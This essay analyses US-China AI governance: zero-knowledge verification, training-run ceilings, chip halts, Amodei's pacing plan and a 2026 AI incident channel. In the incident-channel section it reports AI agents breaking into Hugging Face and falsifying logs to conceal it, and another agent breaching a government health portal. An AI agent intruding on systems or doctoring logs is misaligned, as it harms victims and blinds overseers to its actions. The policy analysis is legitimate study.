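*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a claim is true without giving the verifier any other information. For example, a company could give the verifier a hash of its model and later prove that this model had produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. If the claim were false, the company would have only a small chance of producing a convincing proof. The verifier would not need to trust the company's hardware.

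The main obstacle has been the computation such proofs require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares two benchmarks and finds that a model ran about 500,000 times faster without the proofs than with them. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take nearly six days. Several earlier proof systems also failed to hide a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

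*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to make such proofs usable in commercial AI services, and it lists what they would still disclose, including usage counts, response times, the dates of model updates, an upper limit on the model's size and a record of outages. Customers of commercial services already see some of this information, but all of it could be new to a rival if the proofs came from a military data center.

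The claim can also reveal too much. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a public claim may be true of only one possible system, so that anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct the system. In a less extreme case, a proof that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations reveals little about its size, while a proof that it used between 4.1 and 4.2 × 10^25 reveals its size almost exactly.

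### How soon the methods could work

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made difficult assumptions, including that armed forces would use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty might regulate even those uses. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centers and build another data center, checked by both sides, for computations on private data.

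Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful, but they wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. The two studies are not fully independent, because Scher contributed to both.

Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Relying on inspections would make an early agreement easier to verify but harder for the leading power to accept, because the methods that would keep inspectors away from its secrets are the least mature. An agreement signed soon would probably need more intrusive checks than one signed five years later.

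Auditors of AI companies face the same difficulty even when no rival state is involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the trade-off between transparency and security as one of three problems that auditors must solve before the most thorough audits become practical.

### Why narrow data can still be revealing

Daley doubts that better technology will steadily make inspection safer. The AI systems that detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Even the zero-knowledge system in *FlashProve-Next* could supply such information, because it would disclose model updates and outages.

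Suppose a laboratory reports only the start and end dates of each large training run. If satellite images show cooling equipment at two distant sites starting up on the days when several of those runs begin, an analyst could infer that the sites work together. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them again years later with better systems, so the inspected state has to guess what future analysts could learn from them.

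Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of espionage grows.

He proposes measuring the leakage before negotiators fix their positions. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. He also wants experts from both countries to test systems together in short cycles. Scientists spent two decades preparing the verification system for the nuclear test ban, a pace that would be too slow for AI.

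The argument is persuasive about the direction of the risk but includes no estimate of its size. A rival with good satellites, informants and access to company publications may already know a laboratory's schedule, in which case the extra report would add little. The inspected state could also use better analysis to test what its own reports revealed before sending them.

### When the leader would refuse anyway

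Daley's condition for an agreement does not depend on leaks. He imagines a deal that requires each side to declare its largest training runs in advance. Both have reason to accept if neither expects a small lead to last and if being surprised would be harmful. But if a large enough lead could give one side a lasting and decisive advantage, advance warning would weaken that advantage. A state that was behind might welcome this, while the leader would have no incentive to take part.

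Suppose the leader thinks it has a 20 percent chance of turning its lead into a lasting advantage worth 100 units, and that declaring its runs would cut the chance to 10 percent. Monitoring would then reduce its expected gain by 10 units. If warning of the other side's runs is worth 6 units, the leader refuses. If the chance is only 5 percent and monitoring halves it, the expected loss is 2.5 units and the leader accepts. The leader would make the same decisions even if the monitoring system leaked nothing.

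Between rival states, even a check that reveals only whether one side is complying can give the other valuable information. A leading state that refused such a check might be planning to cheat, or it might simply not want its rival to know that a large training run had begun. The forum post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that an honest party has no legitimate reason to refuse a check this limited. That may be true of a cloud company that promises not to train its models on customers' data, but it doesn't always hold between rival states.

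## Would limits on AI development preserve the American lead?

As well as inspecting AI development, governments could limit it by capping the size of training runs, stopping the supply of new chips or pausing work on better models. Critics in each country suspect that such limits would mainly help the other.

### Suspicion on both sides

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Americans wanted to talk about systems that escape human control. Four attendees later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated that danger as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

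Beijing may also have cared less about the risk. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building human-level AI, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He points out that the heads of China's top laboratories openly complain about a shortage of compute, and concludes that China is behind because it cannot keep up rather than because it chose another goal.

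The two governments did reach one agreement that November, in Peru, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. It restricts only that use of AI and does not stop China from catching up, which may have made it easier to accept.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Xinhua reported that a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about these calls two days later. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. According to Legal Daily, he said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. He neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. The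 state newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

Chinese scholars differ in how hopeful they are about cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued for working together on safety in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), but she accused some countries of trying to shut down the platforms for it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see a "binary logic" in Washington of keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up.

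Anthropic's record gives some grounds for suspecting that limits on AI development are meant to preserve the American lead. In May 2026 the company urged tighter controls on the compute available to Chinese laboratories, hoping that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028". Four months later, its chief executive asked for a slowdown.

Some Americans suspect that limits would erode the American lead. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party ignored them at home. Second, China is behind in models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They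 conclude that Washington should deny China chips, tools and talent and develop AI as fast as it can.

The Geneva talks fit poorly with the theory that Beijing wants limits in order to slow the United States. The American delegation was eager to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI, but China changed the subject. Dodge and Hochberg put more weight on China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They think it could help a country close behind the leader by spreading technology to China and its allies and delaying the leader with regulation. Beijing may therefore want limits only where it can shape the rules.

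The two suspicions can both be reasonable because they concern different limits. Dodge and Hochberg imagine a rule that only the United States obeys, while Chinese critics imagine one that both sides obey with American chip controls still in place. Even when both sides comply, a cap on training runs and a halt to new chips have different effects.

### A ceiling on training runs

A limit on the size of training runs stops the leader first. A follower that is four to seven months behind reaches the limit about four to seven months later, if it has enough chips. After that, neither side can train a model with more compute than the other.

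Their models would still differ, because developers also find better methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose that every year both sides make their largest runs four times bigger and better methods triple what a run of a given size can achieve. A follower six months behind in both has runs half as large and methods about 58 percent as efficient, so the leader's best run is equivalent to about 3.5 of the follower's. Once both reach the ceiling, only the difference in methods remains, and the leader's run is equivalent to about 1.7 of the follower's. The follower is still six months behind, but progress is slower, so the gap in what their models can do is much smaller.

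This result could change if American companies used the chips they no longer need for giant runs to test new methods. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so it could run far more experiments and might widen its lead in methods. Chinese developers could also learn the American methods from publications, former employees or spies, and then the last part of the lead would disappear too.

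China would also need enough chips to reach the ceiling. A training run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s at the training speed assumed earlier, or about a seventh of China's estimated compute. Chinese companies might have to pool chips that they now use separately. A ceiling ten times higher would still stop American companies eventually, but China might be unable to reach it for years, and the American lead would shrink much more slowly.

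A ceiling therefore usually favors the weaker side if neither side has reached it but both could. China would also give up less by accepting one if, as Chan and Sullivan think, it cares more about using AI than about building the best model.

### A halt to new chips

A halt to new AI chips would freeze the ratio of American to Chinese compute. As with missiles, the effect on the weaker side depends on where the ratio was heading. Suppose the United States has 1,600 units of compute and China has 100, and without a halt the United States would add 1,600 more over the next year. If China would add 60, the ratio would rise from 16 to 1 to 20 to 1, and a halt would keep China from falling further behind. If China would add 150, the ratio would fall to about 13 to 1, and a halt would keep China from catching up.

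The first case is closer to the present. Forecasts for 2026 put Huawei's chip output at only a few percent of the American figure, so new production is even more unequal than existing stocks. That could change if Washington allowed large sales to China or if Chinese factories solved their shortage of advanced memory. A permanent halt would also close down the chip industry that Beijing is building to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, so China might refuse a halt even if it would help the country for the next few years.

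Better methods would let each side do more with the chips it had. If methods tripled in efficiency every year and both sides had them, then in about two and a half years China could do with its existing chips what the United States can do with its own today. The United States would still be 16 times ahead then. But if both governments mainly fear one dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon, the halt would only delay when both have it.

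### A pause in the leading country alone

Of the possible limits, a pause by American developers alone most obviously favors China. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would cap training worldwide, estimate that the United States could pause by itself for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed. It estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if they could not follow the Americans closely. Following helps them because they can train on the outputs of American models, buy similar training material more cheaply once Americans have paid to develop it, and copy techniques that have already worked. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that slower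 American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

The table shows how much this matters. It starts from a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index and progress of 14 points a year, both close to the current figures. The other rates are illustrative.

| American progress in a year | Chinese progress in a year | Gap at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
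| 14 points | 14 points | United States ahead by 8 |
| 0 | 14 | China ahead by 6 |
| 7 | 14 | United States ahead by 1 |
| 7 | 10, because there is less to copy | United States ahead by 5 |
| 7 | 7 | United States ahead by 8 |
| 28 | 14 | United States ahead by 22 |

The cycling argument works better for a slowdown than for a complete stop. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers could still copy their existing models and close the 8-point gap in about seven months without slowing down. They would have nobody to follow only after they caught up. If their progress then fell by half, they would end the year 3 points ahead instead of 6.

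ChinaTalk mainly discusses slowdowns, including the option of restricting the compute or AI assistance that American laboratories use for research. Each step forward needs several times more compute than the last, so losing some compute delays a laboratory less than one might expect. At the growth rates used above for training runs, in which size and methods together multiply results by 12 a year, a company that lost half its compute would fall back by a little over three months. That is about half of the present lead, although the company would also have fewer chips for experiments. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such restrictions would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

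The other option is to let laboratories keep building new models but make them test each one for longer before release. If copying American models saves China about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the real gap may hardly change, although the publicly available models would look closer in ability. Longer testing would delay the use of AI but not its development, so it would do little about accidents inside the laboratories.

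### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a training ceiling of 10^24 operations, which is unusual because both countries have already passed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train a larger successor, and the agreement would also restrict research on better methods. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had learned to control AI much smarter than humans.

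The treaty would preserve the American lead in some respects. Under this ceiling, China could not catch up by building bigger models, as it could under a higher one. If both sides obeyed, American companies would keep the better models and many more chips to run them on. The larger stock of chips would also help the United States if the treaty collapsed, just as its larger stock of plutonium would if a fissile material cutoff collapsed.

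Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They say little about why, but the reason is probably that the lead is worth much less if nobody can build on it. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips partly to train better models, which the treaty would forbid. China would also get an equal place on the council that governs the agreement, despite being behind.

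Compared with a continued race, the treaty would therefore help China if the United States was about to pull away and help the United States if China was about to catch up. Both outcomes would matter less to anyone who accepts the paper's main premise, that a race would probably end in disaster for both countries.

All of this assumes that both sides comply, and the low ceiling makes compliance harder to ensure. At the speed assumed earlier, about 80 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year. The 80,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example could perform a thousand times as many. Secret research would add to the danger. If one side broke the research ban and tripled the efficiency of its methods every year for four years while the other side obeyed, a permitted run by the first side would achieve as much as a run 81 times larger does with today's methods.

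Dodge and Hochberg's warning is strongest here, because the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. An American researcher who knew of a secret project could tell Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese researcher would face much greater risks for doing so. But the United States would have more chips to cheat with and better methods to start from, so China would also have reason to worry. If each side could detect the other's violations only after a year or two, the American head start might matter more than China's secrecy.

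A third country could also cause the treaty to fail. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably overtake them in a couple of years, so they want nearly every state to join.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. In November he added that laws should set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of building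 its successors.

Amodei would keep chip controls throughout. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay also asked Washington not to sell China chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers. He also supports measures against the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

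These measures are necessary to his plan because the American lead is so short. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that people who said China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down were "absolutely correct". At the time, he proposed using export controls to lengthen the lead and spending part of it on safety. If the lead were two years, he suggested, the United States might spend six months of it that way. Now that the lead is six or seven months, taking six months for safety would use up nearly all of it.

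In his September essay, he asks for more time than that, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If only the democracies delayed by a year and China's progress continued at the same rate, China would reach those levels about five months before they did. If tighter controls and less copying raised China's lag to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates, the democracies would stay just ahead after a one-year delay but not after a two-year delay. Even this is optimistic, because the lag would take time to grow. Amodei acknowledges that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*.

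The second step therefore favors China unless the controls work very well, while the third favors the United States if China accepts it. When both countries advance at 7 points a year, as in the fifth row of the table, the gap stays at 8 points, but China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level. China would be agreeing not to advance faster than the United States while the United States kept it short of chips. This is close to what Chinese critics mean by containment, even if the purpose is safety.

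China might still gain from such an agreement if the alternative is the last row of the table. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026 because it now helps build the next generation of AI. If this continues and the country with the best models benefits most, the American lead could grow from 8 points to 22 in a year. A common speed limit would then slow the United States more than China. Beijing would have to believe that the acceleration is real, that the United States would otherwise pull far ahead, and that American companies would obey the limit. The first claim comes from an American company with an interest in the outcome, and China could verify compliance only through inspections that American companies have good reason to resist.

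Beijing could instead propose a fixed ceiling on AI development, set below the level that Amodei considers dangerous but high enough for China to catch up first. Neither country could go past the ceiling until both agreed to raise it, which would give researchers time to work on safety. The United States would lose most of its lead. Amodei would probably object, because he regards that lead as part of what keeps AI safe, but China is unlikely to sign an agreement meant partly to preserve it.

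## Would an AI incident channel make the leader's operations safer?

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, though they are far from agreeing on limits to AI development. Like the encounter rules at sea, the channel is meant to keep accidents from becoming crises and doesn't limit any capability, so the seat-belt objection could apply to it too.

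### What the two governments agreed

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents. SI, or "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

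The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same elements, and neither version defines an incident. The Chinese text keeps the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name, but according to Mint, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would discuss protocols for dangers such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

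The stronger side asked for the channel, as a seat-belt critic would expect, but some Chinese experts also wanted more contact. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years while incidents involving frontier systems grew more common. An expert quoted by China Daily listed crisis communication among areas for limited cooperation, which he called "not a concession" but "responsible self-protection".

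The Chinese and US governments have different hopes for the dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

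### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Judging by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the channel was still being set up at that point.

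It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither government appears to have announced one, although China's Commerce Ministry announced that a new bilateral Board of Trade met by video on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Trump and Xi met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel.

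American officials claimed more the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go beyond their countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear command. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

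### From detection to warning

Neither government has published a procedure for the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that to create one, both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country, he said, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

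The best-known incident of 2026 shows how the first step can go wrong. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

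The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer knew it was the source. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent several days investigating an apparent American attack before Washington had anything to report. Falsified logs would also make an early warning less reliable, because the developer might not know everything its agents had done.

The next step is for the company to tell its government. Bessent wants developers to be liable for what their agents do, and said that the Hugging Face incident was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents". Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also to keep quiet about the ones nobody else has noticed. A reporting law would have to make silence worse for a company than disclosure.

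Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings than Chan's, including some before any damage. With Chan's, officials might have to wait for the harm to become clear.

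Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The final step is the warning to the other government. Suppose an American company's agent has entered a Chinese hospital's network. A useful warning might include these items:

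| Item in the warning | Use to China | What it reveals about the American side |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the network and time of entry | Finding the intrusion in its own records | How long the developer took to notice |
| Whether the agent is still active | Deciding whether to disconnect the hospital | Whether the developer can stop its own agents |
| The software flaw the agent used | Repairing it | How well the model can hack, and a flaw that may also exist in American networks |
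| Signs that identify the agent | Telling it apart from human hackers | How the developer monitors its agents |
| The model and its task | Judging whether it could happen again | Unreleased models and current research |

The first two items would be enough for an emergency. A warning that gave only the network, the time and whether the agent was still running would let China contain the damage while revealing little about the model. The other three would help prevent another incident, but they are more sensitive.

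China's reply could reveal whether the hospital's defenses had worked. If China said it had already found the intrusion, Washington would learn that they had. If it asked for more details, Washington might infer that they had not. A bare acknowledgment would avoid this but would leave the American company not knowing whether the hospital was safe.

### Which side would have more to report

In most of the publicly known cases of 2026 in which AI agents entered outside systems, the agents came from American developers. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If this pattern continued, the United States would send most of the warnings, and China would learn more about American failures than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. The channel would then expose the stronger side more, contrary to the usual Chinese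 argument.

There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. American companies have far more compute to run agents on, and their best models are better at hacking. But the difference may be smaller than the public record suggests. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a user can run one on a private server. If the model then breaks into something, its developer may never find out and so have nothing to report, even if the damage is serious. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks.

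Chinese companies would also have to consider American export controls, including the November rule on rented compute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. If a Chinese company reported that its agent had escaped from a rented data center in Malaysia, the US Commerce Department would learn where the company obtained its compute. A warning that named only the affected American network would avoid this problem.

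Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, wants American companies to disclose risks first. He says neither side needs to share model weights. That sequence makes some sense if American developers have the most capable agents and the most incidents. It would also let China see what American companies disclosed before deciding how much to disclose.

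Liu is right that a warning does not require weights, but an incident report would be unlikely to leak them anyway. The more sensitive details are the flaw an agent exploited, how its developer detected this, and the existence of an unreleased model. A promise to keep weights out of the channel would protect none of these details, so the two governments would need separate rules for them.

### Whether the channel would excuse intrusions

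The seat-belt comparison only partly fits AI agents. The United States sends reconnaissance planes toward China to collect intelligence, but a company whose agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital gains nothing it wanted. The company already has reasons to prevent such accidents, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, and a government hotline would not remove those reasons.

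Geography also matters less for AI agents than for ships. American ships can sail near China more easily than Chinese ships can sail near California, but an agent in either country can reach the other's networks through the internet. The two sides still differ in how many agents they run and how capable those agents are.

The channel could still encourage more risk-taking if developers or officials came to worry less about the consequences. Suppose American agents accidentally enter Chinese networks ten times a year, and each entry has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious crisis between the two governments. On average, that would cause one crisis every ten years. If warnings cut the chance to 0.25 percent but carelessness doubled the number of entries to 20, there would be one every 20 years.

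China would have fewer crises, but its companies and hospitals would suffer ten more intrusions a year. It would benefit only if it thought one crisis was worse than 200 ordinary intrusions. If intrusions did not rise, China would benefit however it weighed the two. The channel is too new for anyone to know how developers would respond.

The objection is stronger for intrusions that a government orders. An intelligence agency could send an AI agent into a Chinese network and, if China caught it, claim through the channel that a company had lost control of it. Suppose China finds 20 American agents in its networks in a year, 15 there by accident and five spying. If Washington reports only the 15 accidents, China can infer that the other five are spying. If Washington also reports three of those five as accidents, China receives 18 warnings and cannot tell which three are false.

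Beijing could ask for proof, such as the company's records of what the agent was supposed to be doing. More detailed records would be harder to fake, but they would also reveal more about the model and its developer. A warning that revealed almost nothing would avoid that risk, but Beijing could easily dismiss it as an excuse. Here the transparency–security trade-off constrains the stronger side.

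Even an honest accident could help the United States. If an American company's AI agent copied files from a Chinese network, the company would have them, and the US government might be able to obtain them. China could not verify an American promise to delete them. Beijing could reasonably insist on a rule that a warning does not settle who was responsible or who should pay for the damage. That rule would answer the complaint that the channel excuses intrusions, without requiring either side to reveal more.

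Chinese experts have criticized the wider American approach on similar grounds. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks give this view some support. In the CNBC interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips.

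### How much the channel could achieve

Triolo and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors tighter chip controls, both see some value in talking but emphasize different obstacles. Triolo sees the main obstacles as practical. He told VOA that a channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

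McGuire thinks the competition limits what talks can achieve. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. He said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence.

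In September the governments agreed to have a channel but announced no threshold and no duty for companies to report. If McGuire is right that they can go little further, the channel may never get the parts that Triolo thinks it needs. Trump's position adds to the difficulty. He said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Even a domestic reporting law, which would not be international regulation, would require his administration to accept new duties for American companies.

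Staffing could also delay a response. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American delegation consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. A diplomat who received a warning about an agent inside a hospital network would have to find an engineer before anyone could act on it.

China's selective use of military hotlines is another reason for caution. Chinese officials would have a strong reason to answer a call warning that an American AI agent was loose in a Chinese network, because the call, like those they took in 2020, would be about a danger to China. They would have less reason to answer if the agent were Chinese and the Americans were calling to complain.
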